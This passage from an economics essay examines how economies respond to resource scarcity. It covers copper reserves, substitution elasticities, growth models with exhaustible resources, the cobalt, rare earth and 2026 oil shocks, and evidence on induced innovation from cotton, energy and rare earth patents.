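Brian Skinner, a geologist at Yale, raised the more serious possibility that costs would jump suddenly once miners used up the rich ores. Nearly all mined copper comes from sulfide minerals, which form separate grains that miners can sort from the waste rock before smelting. Most copper in ordinary rock is scattered through silicate minerals, where single copper atoms replace other atoms. Miners cannot sort those out, so they would have to process the whole rock. *The Uncertain Future*, a later chapter of Tilton's 2001 study, reports Skinner's estimate that this could take 10 to 100 times as much energy. Skinner also suspected that many metals have two peaks in their distribution, a small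 one in rich ores and a large one in very poor rock, with little in between. If so, the quantity of metal would not rise steadily as miners moved to lower grades.

The evidence is thin on both sides. Tilton notes that Skinner argued mainly from theory, and the data on grades come mostly from working mines, so they are of little use for judging rock that nobody has tried to mine. Michael Gerst's study of copper deposits, which Schwerhoff and Stuermer cite, could neither confirm nor rule out a break. Companies have little reason to investigate silicate copper while sulfide ores last. This weakens Tilton's claim that depletion "will not be a surprise", because it would be hard to foresee such a jump from extraction costs.

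A copper mine also takes an average of 17.5 years to go from discovery to production, according to S&P Global. Of the 263 major deposits found between 1990 and 2025, 165 have yet to produce anything, and only 17 of those have reached construction or the stage just before production. Explorers now drill to about 600 metres on average, almost 50% deeper than in 2010, and they have found less copper since 2000 than in the 1990s alone. That comparison exaggerates the decline, because estimates of a deposit's size grow as companies drill, and they have had longer to drill the older deposits. But a deposit still waiting for a feasibility study is little help to a buyer who needs copper within five years.

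Some reported reserves may not count as reserves by a miner's standards. The Geological Survey compiles its figures from governments, companies and trade journals rather than measuring reserves itself, and it sometimes repeats an old figure for years because nobody has supplied a new one. Its table gives Australia 100 million tons of copper, but Flanagan adds in a footnote that only 27 million meet the country's own code for reporting reserves. The difference is more than three years of world production. Adelman likewise observed that Persian Gulf oil reserves were estimated more generously than American practice would allow.

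Production figures are much harder to inflate than reserve figures, and they show that the old limits were far too low even if none of today's reported reserves exist. Miners have produced 712 million tons of copper since 1970, two and a half times that year's reserves. In 1944 an expert mission estimated that the Persian Gulf had 21 billion barrels of proved and probable oil, and the region had produced 188 billion by the end of 1993.

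### Where the stock really is fixed

The fixed-stock view holds for a single deposit. Kern River lasted far longer than anyone expected, but mines and oil fields do close, and when one does, new reserves on another continent don't help the town that depended on it.

It is also roughly right over periods too short for anyone to respond. At a given price and level of technology, only a certain amount of any mineral is worth extracting, and that amount is a real limit for the next few years. The 1973 oil shortage was an example.

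Investment adds to reserves only where more of the same material exists in a less convenient form. Copper miners could move from 2% ore to 1%, but American loggers had no such option once the old-growth forest was gone.

Even the copper in the earth's crust is a fixed stock. Tilton calculated that it would last 84 million years at a constant rate of mining, but only 723 years if mining grew by 2% a year. Costs would stop that growth much sooner, and people would then have to rely on copper already above ground or on substitutes.

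## How users replace a resource that becomes expensive

When a resource becomes expensive, buyers can respond before new mines open. They can switch to another material, as loudspeaker makers did when the price of cobalt rose in the late 1950s and they replaced cobalt magnets with ceramic ones. They can use capital in place of energy, as a household does when it buys insulation to burn less gas. They can recycle scrap. They can choose a different product that does the same job, such as a wind turbine with a gearbox, which can work without the powerful magnets used in gearless turbines. Or they can do without, by driving less or shutting a factory for a month.

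Each response reduces demand for newly extracted material, which helps lower the price, but some are much worse for the buyer than others. A family that has switched to an electric stove and a family that can no longer afford cooking gas both stop buying gas, so they cannot be told apart from prices and quantities alone.

### The elasticity of substitution

If a resource becomes 10% more expensive relative to other inputs and firms then use about 5% less of it for each unit of the others, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. To work out what a given elasticity means for a whole economy, economists often use this production function:

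Y = [(1 − a) × X^((σ − 1)/σ) + a × R^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Y is output, R is the resource, and X is everything else, such as labour and machines. All three are set to 1 today. a is the resource's present share of costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula is undefined when σ is exactly 1, so economists use its limit, the Cobb–Douglas function Y = X^(1 − a) × R^a.

Suppose the resource makes up 5% of costs, and the economy has to manage with 99% less of it while X stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is 1 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 100), or about 17% of its old level. The table also gives the price buyers would then pay for the resource, relative to the price of output:

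| Elasticity | Output | Resource price | Resource's share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% of today's | 280 times today's | 84% |
| 1 | 79% | 79 times | 5% |
| 2 | 91% | 10 times | 0.5% |

The resource starts at 5% of costs in all three cases, so a small share of costs is poor evidence that an economy could manage without a resource.

How much extra labour and machines would help depends on the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1, the economy could restore its old output with 27% more labour and machines. At 0.5, even unlimited labour and machines would raise output only from 17% to 20% of its old level, because output can never exceed twenty times R. At 2, the economy could lose the resource entirely and still produce 90% as much as before.

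### What the 1974 models proved

In 1974 Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta with Geoffrey Heal asked whether an economy could maintain its consumption forever if production required a resource in finite supply. The answer is not obvious, because at an elasticity of substitution of 1, resource use can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it.

Solow considered an economy with a constant population and no technical progress. He proved that consumption can stay constant for ever if capital has a larger share of output than the resource does. To hold output steady, resource use has to follow

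R ∝ K^(−α/β)

where K is capital, α is capital's share and β is the resource's share. If capital has 30% and the resource 5%, doubling the capital lets resource use fall to one sixty-fourth. With the shares the other way round, doubling the capital would cut resource use by only 11%, and any finite stock would run out.

John Hartwick showed in 1977 that consumption stays constant if society invests all its income from the resource in capital. In the example, society would save 5% of output each year. If its capital is worth three years' output and never wears out, it can keep output constant forever with a resource stock equal to only twelve years of initial use. The World Bank economist Kirk Hamilton found in *Sustainable Development, the Hartwick Rule and Optimal Growth* that consumption has to decline if the elasticity is below 1.

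Stiglitz added technical progress and population growth. He proved that, at an elasticity of 1, consumption per head can last if the rate of technical progress divided by the rate of population growth is at least the resource's share. With a 5% share and population growth of 1% a year, progress of 0.05% a year is enough.

Dasgupta and Heal showed that a society might not choose a path that sustains consumption, even where one exists. If people discount the future at a constant rate and technology does not improve, the plan they prefer eventually lets consumption fall towards zero. Solow, by contrast, had assumed that every generation counts equally.

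The basic versions of these models fit the historical record badly. Extraction costs nothing in them, so the price rises at the rate of interest and use shrinks every year. Hart (2016), in *Non-renewable resources in the long run*, points out that prices have shown no long-run trend, while the use of metals and energy has grown roughly in line with world output. Hart also finds that their share of world spending has stayed about constant, which is consistent with the Cobb–Douglas function but would be true at any elasticity if the price is flat and use grows with output. Economists can therefore learn very little from a century of flat prices about how well the world would cope with much less metal.

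### Do physical minimums rule this out?

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen called the Solow and Stiglitz result a "conjuring trick". He argued that labour and machines only transform materials and energy. His former student Herman Daly compared the models to a recipe in which more cooks and a bigger oven make up for missing flour. The extra machines are also made of materials.

The numbers in the example support them. After 600 years of Hartwick's rule, the economy would have eleven times its original capital and produce the same output from less than a millionth of the original resource flow, which no engineer could achieve if the resource were copper wire or diesel.

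Solow and Stiglitz replied in 1997. Stiglitz said that such models were meant for the next 50 or 60 years, not for eternity. This shorter horizon is a weaker defence than it seems, because in the example resource use has already fallen to one sixty-fourth of its initial level after 60 years. Solow's reply was stronger. He expected renewable resources to replace exhaustible ones, so the economy as a whole would still have resources to make things from. Output is also measured by value, not weight, so it can grow when people pay more for a better phone that contains less metal.

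In 1978 H. E. Goeller and Alvin Weinberg surveyed the materials that industrial societies use. In Hart's summary, they found that nearly all the main ones were effectively inexhaustible or had good substitutes, except fossil fuels and phosphorus. Other sources can supply energy, but crops cannot grow without phosphorus, so farmers can only waste less of it and recover more. Goeller and Weinberg expected a slow transition, possibly lasting centuries, to an "Age of Substitutability" based on abundant materials and recycling. Hart thinks they had little basis for their conclusions, since they had no economic model of demand or prices.

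Daly and Georgescu-Roegen were right that each process needs a minimum amount of resources, and Solow was right that an economy can change its processes. None of the 1974 theorems shows how quickly it can do so.

### Cobalt after 1978

Cobalt makes jet engine parts resistant to heat, and manufacturers also use it in magnets, cutting tools and paint. In 1978 rebels invaded the mining region of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), the largest cobalt producer. Shedd's *Cobalt* gives average prices of $5.62 a pound in 1977 and $32.83 in 1979. Zaire produced more cobalt in 1978 than in 1977, but demand was booming, the American government had stopped selling from its stockpile, and frightened buyers were building up their own stocks.

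For the Congressional Budget Office, Barbera (1982), in *Cobalt*, compared American use in 1976–1980 with what each industry would have used at its old ratio of cobalt to output. Total use was 19% lower, at 18.0 million pounds a year instead of 22.2 million. He also estimated long-run price elasticities, meaning the percentage by which use eventually falls when the price rises by 1%:

| Use | Reduction, 1976–1980 | Long-run price elasticity |
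|---|---|---|
| Ceramics | 38% | 0.37 |
| Machinery | 24% | 0.27 |
| Magnets | 22% | 0.41 |
| Paints | 15% | 0.63 |
| Jet engines and turbines | 10% | 0.17 |
| Chemical catalysts | 6% | 0.10 |

Barbera's method attributes the whole reduction to price, although some paint makers were already moving to water-based paints that need no cobalt. But prices jumped only about halfway through the period, so the reduction at the end must have been larger than the average.

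When an input is a small part of costs, its price elasticity is close to its elasticity of substitution. Barbera's average for cobalt was 0.32, well below the value of 1 in the Cobb–Douglas function. At that elasticity, use would eventually have fallen by about 38% if the price had stayed at $25 instead of $5.50.

Manufacturers responded at very different speeds. By 1980 nearly all car radios had ceramic magnets. Toolmakers cut the cobalt in their carbide alloys from about 10% to 7% by 1981, and scrap rose from 2.4% of American cobalt consumption to 6.9%. Engine makers already had suitable alloys with little or no cobalt, but safety testing delayed their full introduction until 1981. Engine makers also had less reason to hurry, because they could outbid every other buyer. A military engine cost at least $3 million and contained about 900 pounds of cobalt, so even at $100 a pound the metal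 would have been no more than about 3% of the price.

By 1983 the price was back to $5.76. Substitution, recession and new production capacity had all helped to lower it. Some manufacturers then put cobalt back into certain products to improve performance, according to Mining Engineering's *Global trends affecting the supply security of cobalt* (2017). A later review, *The cobalt market revisited*, concluded that users' adjustments had done little to offset the market's basic weaknesses, including its dependence on the Congo. In 2025 the Congolese government banned cobalt exports from February to October and then introduced quotas, and the price rose from under $10 a pound, according to MMTA's *Cobalt beyond the Congo*.

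### Rare earths after 2010

Many electric cars and wind turbines use powerful magnets made with neodymium, one of the rare earths. Miners extract these metals together, and by 2010 about 98% of the world's supply came from China.

China cut its export quotas by 40% in 2010, according to *Exploring the divergence of rare earth trade networks*, and during a dispute over islands that year it also restricted shipments to Japan. Prices soared and peaked in 2011. Sprecher, Daigo and colleagues (2017), in *Novel Indicators for the Quantification of Resilience in Critical Material Supply Chains*, reconstructed what happened to neodymium magnets from 220 recorded events and interviews with 16 experts. They offer their estimates as orders of magnitude:

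| Response | Delay | Speed, as share of the market per year |
|---|---|---|
| Switching magnets or redesigning products | A few months to 5 years | 10% |
| Changing the magnet's composition | 2–3 years of research, then 1–5 years | 15% |
| New mining outside China | 1–13 years | 4% |
| Recycling | 5–8 years | Under 1% |

Recovery took about two years. Roughly a tenth of one large supplier's customers switched to samarium–cobalt magnets, which raised the price of those magnets by about 10%, and some makers of audio equipment almost completely stopped using rare-earth magnets. Magnet makers also learned to use up to 50% less dysprosium, a rare earth that keeps magnets working at high temperatures. They did this within three years because they had already done the basic research for another purpose, before dropping the method as too expensive.

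Mines outside China raised their rare earth output from 3,500 tons before the crisis to 16,000 tons in 2014. Existing mines that began to recover rare earths alongside other metals provided the first increase within a year, whereas an entirely new mine took 4 to 13 years. Companies announced at least seven recycling plants, but the supply of recycled material remained negligible. Magnets are hard to recycle because they are small, sealed inside other products and made in many different alloys, and two years of high prices were not enough to overcome these obstacles.

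Not every buyer found a replacement. About a fifth of the same supplier's customers accepted weaker magnets, and some European manufacturers stopped production for a time. Japanese customers made one trader, Santoku, buy an extra year's stock at peak prices, and it could not recover the money when prices fell. Stockpiling protects a company that does it in time, but doing it during a shortage makes the shortage worse for other buyers.

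The restrictions failed because of evasion as well as substitution. Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*, which argues for confidence in markets, says that smugglers moved 15 to 30% of Chinese production and exporters used loopholes in the quotas. It puts China's market share at about 70% by 2014, while the output figures in Sprecher and colleagues imply about 86%. Magnet manufacturing became more concentrated in China after the crisis.

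In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, and for magnets containing them. In October it announced much wider controls, which it suspended for a year in November. Semafor's *The US is paying the price for complacency with China* still put China's share of global supply at 90% that autumn. In the Cato Institute's *Global Industry Will Outmaneuver China's Rare Earth Export Controls*, Marian Tupy predicts that manufacturers will adapt as they did after 2010.

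Tupy is probably right that the market will adapt, but it could take longer this time. Foreign ore does not help a carmaker who needs finished magnets, and magnet makers have already made the easiest cuts in their use of dysprosium. If new mines take as long to open as they did after 2010, the ones announced in 2025 will open between 2029 and 2038.

### Oil in 2026

Oil users have had much less time. In 2026 the war between the United States, Israel and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for most of the Persian Gulf's oil exports. The World Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026) projects that world oil supply will fall by 5.2% that year and consumption by 2.5%. It forecasts that Brent crude, the main international benchmark, will average $91 a barrel, up from $69 in 2025.

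A 32% higher price and 2.5% lower consumption imply a price elasticity of about 0.09, less than a third of Barbera's long-run figure for cobalt. This estimate is rough. Consumption would probably have grown without the war, so users cut back by more than 2.5%. But some of them could not get fuel at any price, and governments also took steps to limit its use, as the World Bank had expected in its April forecast, described in S&P Global's *Prolonged war could send oil up to $115/b* (2026).

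The short-run response was clearest in the first weeks. The World Bank estimates that oil supply fell by 10.1 million barrels a day in March, while consumption was only 0.8 million lower than a year earlier. People still had the same cars, boilers and jobs to drive to, so stored oil had to cover most of the gap. Without those stocks, the price would have had to rise much further. At an elasticity of 0.09, cutting consumption by the full 5.2% would require an average price of about $124.

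The World Bank and the International Energy Agency (IEA) attribute the lost oil demand both to people replacing oil and to people going without it, but do not give a figure for each. Electric vehicles are replacing oil, particularly in China, and cars are becoming more efficient. The IEA also attributes some of the drop to missing exports of refined products and liquefied petroleum gas from the Gulf, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Many poorer households cook with that gas, and when it doesn't arrive they go back to wood or cook less.

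The timing suggests that much of the fall in oil demand was hardship or delay rather than replacement. According to the IEA, demand was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier in the second quarter and 3.8 million lower in the third, and the agency expects a gap of 2.7 million in the fourth. Replacement would normally build up as people bought new cars and boilers, but this gap has narrowed as Gulf exports recovered. *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (Cui Kexin, 2026) reports that the IEA expects demand to fall by 2.7 million barrels a day in 2026 as a whole and regain 2.0 million in 2027. Part of that rebound would be ordinary growth, so it is not an exact measure of how much lost demand will return.

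Replacing oil also raises demand for other things. The World Bank expects metal prices to rise by 25% in 2026, with copper, aluminium and tin reaching records, partly because of investment in electric vehicles and renewable energy. Manufacturers can normally replace expensive copper with aluminium, but that helps less when both are at record prices. Food prices are on course to rise by 10%, and *The Commodity Markets Outlook in eight charts* (World Bank, 2026) lists the diversion of crops to biofuels among the causes, along with El Niño and disrupted grain shipments. Drivers who switch to biodiesel avoid part of the oil shortage, but they help make food more expensive for everyone, including households without cars.

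## How high prices steer invention

Manufacturers could replace cobalt magnets with ceramic ones because ceramic magnets already existed. Where no good substitute exists, somebody has to invent one. Induced innovation is invention aimed at saving, finding or replacing an input because it has become expensive.

In a 1932 book about wages, the British economist John Hicks proposed that when relative prices change, people look for inventions that use less of whichever "factor" has become "relatively expensive" (quoted in Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, 1999). A factor is an input such as labour, land or energy.

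### Salter's objection

In 1960 the Australian economist W. E. G. Salter pointed out a gap in this argument. Firms want to lower their total costs, and a pound saved on coal is worth as much as a pound saved on wages. So even when wages rise, a firm has no obvious reason to look for labour-saving inventions in particular.

Research costs money, so firms have to choose what to look for. Salter would be right if inventions simply turned up and firms only had to accept or refuse them. Suppose a firm spends 60 on labour and 40 on energy, and can afford one research project, which will cut its use of either input by 10%. A labour project saves 6 and an energy project saves 4. If the price of energy doubles, the energy bill rises to 80 and the energy project saves 8, so the firm should switch to it even though it still cares only about its total costs.

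Syed Ahmad made a similar argument in 1966, using a curve of all the techniques that inventors could develop with a given research budget. Hans Binswanger later added uncertainty about whether the research would succeed. Popp (1998) explains in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* that firms in Binswanger's model do more research on saving an input when they expect to spend more on that input in total, and less when such research becomes less productive.

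The value of saving an input depends on the firm's total spending on it, not just its price. If a firm spends only 1 on an input and the price doubles, using 10% less saves 0.2, so the firm should keep working on saving labour. Jet engine makers were in this position with cobalt after 1978.

Nordhaus criticised these theories in 1973 for assuming a set of possible inventions without explaining where it came from, and for ignoring the possibility that this year's research uses up the easy ideas and makes next year's harder.

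### The scarce input or the abundant one?

An inventor selling machines must also consider how many customers there will be. The economist Daron Acemoglu included this in his theory of directed technical change, which he set out in general form in 2002. Hanlon (2014) explains the model in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* using two kinds of cotton. Inventors pay a fixed cost to design a machine that works with only one kind, then sell it to the firms that use that kind.

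When an input becomes scarce, the goods people make with it become more expensive, so a machine that gets more out of each unit of the input is more valuable. Acemoglu calls this the price effect, and it encourages research on the scarce input. But inventors can also sell fewer machines for that input, because there is less of it. This market-size effect encourages research on the abundant input.

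The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which effect is stronger. Once inventors have had time to respond, and if research is equally productive for both inputs:

relative technology is proportional to (relative quantity)^(σ − 1)

relative price is proportional to (relative quantity)^(σ − 2)

If σ is below 1, the price effect wins and inventors work on the scarce input. If σ is above 1, they turn to the abundant one. Suppose the supply of a resource halves while the supply of the other input stays the same. The table compares the resource with the other input, as a multiple of the position before the shortage:

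| Elasticity | Price, old technology | Spending, old technology | Technology in the long run | Price in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Inventors tend to work on whatever buyers spend more on. If the supply of a resource halves and the elasticity is 0.5, buyers can't easily do without it, so its price quadruples and their spending on it doubles. This attracts inventors, whose machines bring the price down to 2.83 times its old level. If the elasticity is 2, buyers switch so readily that they spend less on the resource than before. Inventors then improve the substitute, and demand for the resource falls until its relative price returns to its original level.

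Scarcity can therefore prompt useful inventions whether substitution is hard or easy. Engineers make the resource go further when substitution is hard, and it stays expensive, but they improve the alternative when substitution is easy. Cobalt is one of the hard cases, with Barbera's estimate at 0.32.

### Farms and cotton mills

The best-known early evidence comes from farming. In 1970 Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan compared the United States and Japan between 1880 and 1960. America had plenty of land and expensive labour, and its inventors produced machines that let one worker farm a larger area. Japan had little land, and its plant breeders developed rice varieties that gave much higher yields with fertiliser, which was becoming cheaper. In both countries, farmers' mix of land, labour, machinery and fertiliser changed broadly in line with relative prices.

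This evidence is suggestive, but Hayami and Ruttan measured what farmers used, not what inventors did. If wages rise and a farmer buys a kind of tractor that has been on sale for years, the figures look the same as if someone had invented the tractor in response. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode also questioned the American half of the story in 1993. They found that land prices rose relative to farm wages for decades before the First World War. That should have encouraged inventors to save land, yet farmers kept mechanising.

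Hanlon's study of the 1860s is stronger evidence, because the shortage was sudden and had nothing to do with British inventors. In 1860 the British cotton industry got 77% of its raw cotton from the American South and 17% from India. The American Civil War began the next year, and a naval blockade cut off much of the Southern supply. Mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirty and had small seeds that clung to the fibre. The saw gins that removed seeds from American cotton tended to cut Indian fibres to pieces.

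Hanlon counted British patents from 1855 to 1876 in 22 categories of machinery for preparing and spinning cotton. Three of these dealt with the problems of Indian cotton: gins, machines for opening and cleaning the compressed fibre, and carding machines that removed dirt. Their share of the patents rose from about 4–6% before the war to more than 15% during it, peaked in 1863, and was back to 6% by 1867. The war roughly tripled the number of patents in these three categories relative to the other 19. Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 ways of choosing three of the 22 categories, and almost none gave so large an effect.

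The new machines also seem to have worked. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of their Indian cotton in 1862, against less than 10% of other cotton. By 1866–1868, waste of Indian cotton had fallen to 16 to 18%. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker that had sold no gins before the war, went through four gin designs in about four years.

British inventors worked on the cotton that mills could get, rather than concentrating on stretching the supply of American cotton as a simple reading of Hicks might suggest. This fits the market-size effect, and so do relative prices. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton as more of it arrived, but from late 1862 its relative price recovered and stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their markets were too small to interest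 inventors, and their relative prices stayed low.

In Acemoglu's model, a full recovery like this requires an elasticity of substitution of about 2 or more. An earlier estimate for Indian and American cotton was 1.96, and Hanlon's own estimates are above 5.5 but very imprecise, so the episode can't confirm the threshold. It shows how fast inventors can respond when the problem is an engineering one and a machine industry already exists. Even so, British cotton output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours.

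### Energy after 1973

Popp tested the same idea on energy, using more than 40,000 American patents from 1970 to 1994. The patents covered 22 technologies, half for supplying energy, such as solar power, and half for using less of it, such as recovering waste heat from factories. He sorted the patents by application date, which is closer to the time of the research than the grant date.

Inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. The oil embargo cannot explain all of this increase, because it began only in October 1973. Solar was an extreme case. For the 11 technologies in its main estimates, *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) reports an average long-run elasticity of 0.354, so a doubling of energy prices eventually raises a technology's share of all patents by about 28%. More than half the effect comes within five years and, at the estimated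 rate of adjustment, about 85% within ten.

Popp matched patents with 13 energy-intensive industries to measure how much these inventions reduced energy use. When energy prices rose, new inventions accounted for about a third of the resulting fall in energy use. The rest came from firms substituting other inputs for energy.

Patents do not show whether anyone can buy a better product, so Newell and his co-authors went through old Sears catalogues and recorded the price, capacity and energy use of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters on sale between 1958 and 1993. They allowed three years for a change in energy prices to affect new models, since manufacturers need about that long to redesign and retool a product line.

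Newell and colleagues separated three kinds of improvement. A product can become both cheaper and more efficient. Saving energy can become less costly relative to the product's other features. Or manufacturers can start selling more efficient models that they already knew how to make. The study found no effect of energy prices on the overall pace of improvement. Higher prices affected its direction for some products but not for others, and they changed which feasible models manufacturers offered. That last response became much stronger after the government required energy labels, presumably because buyers could now see what they would save.

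Much of the progress did not depend on rising prices. The average room air conditioner on sale was about 50% more efficient in 1993 than in 1958, although electricity had become about 9% cheaper relative to other goods. The working-paper version of *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* reports that the total cost of buying and running an air conditioner fell by half, and that of a water heater by about a fifth. These results support Hicks in a limited way. Expensive energy changed what engineers worked on but did not make them more inventive overall.

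The same pattern appears in figures for the whole American economy. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, fitted a production function like the one in the previous section and attributed any changes in energy use it could not otherwise explain to technical progress. They found that firms could hardly replace energy with labour and capital in the short run, and that energy-saving progress accelerated sharply when the oil shocks hit in the 1970s. In the long run, this progress made it much easier for the economy to manage with less energy.

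In an earlier version of the work, *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2012) also found that progress in saving labour and capital tended to slow down when energy-saving progress sped up, as one would expect if a limited number of engineers moved from one problem to the other. Their measure is indirect, however. If heavy industry moves abroad or consumers buy more services, American energy use per unit of output falls without any invention, and at least part of that fall would look like technical progress.

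In electricity generation, expensive fuel encourages inventors to improve existing power stations and to develop replacements for them. *The Determinants of Invention in Electricity Generation Technologies* (Lanzi, Haščič and Johnstone, 2012) studied patents from 11 rich countries between 1978 and 2008. As fossil fuel prices rose, inventors at first patented more fossil fuel and renewable technologies. At higher prices, patents for fossil fuel plants began to decline while those for renewables continued to increase. Fuel prices had no detectable effect on nuclear patents.

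### Which inventors respond

The studies of energy patents count inventions, but Dugoua and Gerarden (2025), in *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition*, traced individual inventors in electricity generation to see how they responded to the price of natural gas. Expensive gas makes solar, wind and nuclear power more competitive. Gas is costly to ship, so its price varies widely between countries, especially after the shale boom made it cheap in North America but not elsewhere.

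A 10% rise in the gas price led inventors already working on clean technologies to produce about 5% more clean inventions each. It also increased the number of people entering the field by up to 6%, depending on their background and how long they had to respond. Combining these effects, Dugoua and Gerarden calculate that a rise in gas prices equivalent to a charge of $51 per ton of carbon dioxide would increase clean patenting by about a quarter. Most of the increase would come from people already in the field.

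Few inventors moved from fossil fuels to clean energy. In a typical year, about 10% of energy inventors had recently worked on both clean and other energy technologies. People who had patented in fossil fuels or related fields but never in clean energy accounted for 4% of clean inventions, while people with no earlier patents accounted for 32%. An expert on gas turbines can't easily become an expert on solar cells. A large or rapid response to prices therefore depends on enough people being trained in the right field before prices rise.

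The rare earth crisis of 2010 is a more recent test with much larger price changes. Prices of individual rare earths rose 10-fold to 45-fold. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025, revised March 2026), Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues ranked industries by how much of each rare earth they needed and how hard it was to replace. They then used a language model to search about 30,000 patents for inventions that saved or replaced rare earths. In one patent, a Korean company redesigned a position sensor to work without a rare earth magnet and gave the recent price increase as its reason.

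Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. There was no clear effect inside China, where manufacturers still had access to rare earths. This contrast makes it less likely that the worldwide growth of electric cars and wind power explains the result. The 7.4% is small beside a 45-fold price rise partly because it measures only the difference between more and less exposed industries. It also counts all patents accumulated so far, so new patents rose by a larger percentage.

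Exports from the more exposed industries also grew slightly faster, by 0.35 percentage points a year. In a model of world trade, Alfaro and colleagues find that new technology would remove almost all the losses that the Chinese restrictions imposed on other countries. But they set the strength of the technological response to match the patent figures, so this result is not independent evidence that the inventions were so effective. The result also assumes that technology has had time to adapt. With technology fixed, the losses in the model are large.

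### What limits the response

High prices can make an invention valuable without making it possible. David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1979 that innovation requires both a market for the invention and the scientific knowledge to produce it. For most of the seventeenth century, English ironmasters had a market for iron made with coal, but did not know how to make it reliably and well. The magnet makers who cut their use of dysprosium after 2010 already had the knowledge they needed.

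A productive field can also run short of good ideas. Most kinds of energy patenting peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices continued to rise until 1981. Government support for energy research was still strong, so Popp looked for the cause of the decline in the research itself. He measured how useful past inventions were to later inventors by how often later patents cited them. New energy patents became less likely to attract citations over time, which suggests that inventors had used up many of the better ideas.

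Popp's estimate of the effect of prices depends heavily on this citation-based measure of knowledge. When he replaced it with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce research. He offers a reasonable explanation, that ideas run out fastest when high prices have drawn many people into the field. But the 0.354 figure is still reliable only to the extent that citations measure knowledge accurately.

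Even a successful invention saves little until people install it. Casey (2017) models this by assuming that each machine needs a fixed amount of energy to run at full capacity, so that users can save energy only by replacing the machine. Suppose the price of fuel rises, an inventor takes four years to develop a boiler that uses 30% less fuel, and a manufacturer takes three more to bring it to market. If one in fifteen boilers wears out each year and is replaced with the new kind, a third of households will have the new kind five years after the launch. Total fuel use will then be 10% lower, twelve years after the price rose.

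Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, because many are worthless, a few are extremely valuable, and some firms keep their best ideas secret. Patenting habits also change over time. American inventors filed about 55,000 successful applications in 1971 and fewer than 32,000 in 1985, so Popp measured each technology's share of the total. To check the quality of cotton patents, Hanlon looked at the minority whose owners paid a substantial renewal fee after three years. These increased at least as strongly during the war as patents in general, so the boom did not consist only of trivial ideas.

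Inventors also keep only part of what their work is worth, because much of the benefit goes to customers and to rivals who build on the idea. In the energy-intensive industries that Popp studied, the median energy patent eventually saved users $14.5 million, while firms spent an average of $2.25 million on research for each patent. A project that would cost $5 million, save society $14 million and earn its inventor $4 million will not go ahead without public money or some other reward. So firms will do too little research on saving a resource even when its price fully reflects its scarcity.

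Finally, inventive effort fades when the shortage ends. Patents for machinery for processing Indian cotton were back to their usual share two years after the Civil War, and the surge in rare earth patents was over after China lifted its export restrictions in 2015. Clean electricity inventions grew rapidly in the 2000s and declined after 2010, soon after shale gas became cheap in North America. Cheap gas can explain only part of that decline, because gas prices did not fall in the same way elsewhere.

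Inventors who try to save a scarce resource care about the price they expect it to have when their work is finished. An inventor who expects the price to fall back in two years has little reason to begin a four-year project, even if the shortage is certain to return later. In the 1860s, many people in Britain believed that the American South would never again produce as much cotton without slavery, which made it worth designing machines for Indian cotton even if the Civil War ended soon. Inventors can also reduce their own rewards, since a good way of saving a resource helps to bring its price down. But the inventions remain, and Indian cotton kept its higher relative price long after inventors had moved on to other things.

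## How much of the outcome prices explain

High prices for cotton, energy and rare earths all attracted inventors, but air conditioners also became more efficient while electricity was getting cheaper. So rising prices may have prevented the forecast shortages, or they may have coincided with improvements that would have come anyway.

A company can invest for profit without responding to scarcity. For example, a mining company that buys bigger trucks to undercut its rivals would buy them even if copper were plentiful.

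### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What we should see if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| Rising prices | Substitution and invention follow a price rise, concentrate on the expensive resource, and fade when it becomes cheap again |
| General scientific progress | Costs fall about as fast in industries that use few natural resources |
| Public research | Advances follow government or charitable programmes, even where inventors could earn little |
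| Cheap energy | Mining costs fall while fuel is cheap and stop falling when it becomes expensive |
| Economies of scale | Costs fall as output grows, with no shortage beforehand |
| New mining regions and trade | Prices drop when large regions open, and countries with poor mines import |
| Slower population growth | Scarcity eases after population growth slows |
| Luck | Results vary by resource and decade, with no consistent cause |

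Rising prices are a good explanation for what happened in sudden shortages, such as the cotton famine of the 1860s. They are a weaker one for changes over a whole century, because the real prices of many metals had no lasting rise for anyone to respond to. General progress and larger mines more easily explain why those prices stayed flat for so long.

The timing gives some support to cheap energy as an explanation for falling mineral prices. Nordhaus found that, relative to American wages, coal and oil became at least five times cheaper between 1880 and 1970, and most minerals also became cheaper over the century. Most of these declines stopped around 1970, shortly before the oil shocks. But productivity growth in the whole private economy also fell, from 2.9% a year before 1973 to 0.9% afterwards, so a general slowdown in progress would explain why the declines stopped too.

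Slower population growth is a weak explanation for the twentieth century, when the number of consumers kept rising, but it could matter a good deal in future. In Nordhaus's formula, halving population growth from 1% to 0.5% a year lowers the technical progress an economy needs from 0.25% to 0.15%.

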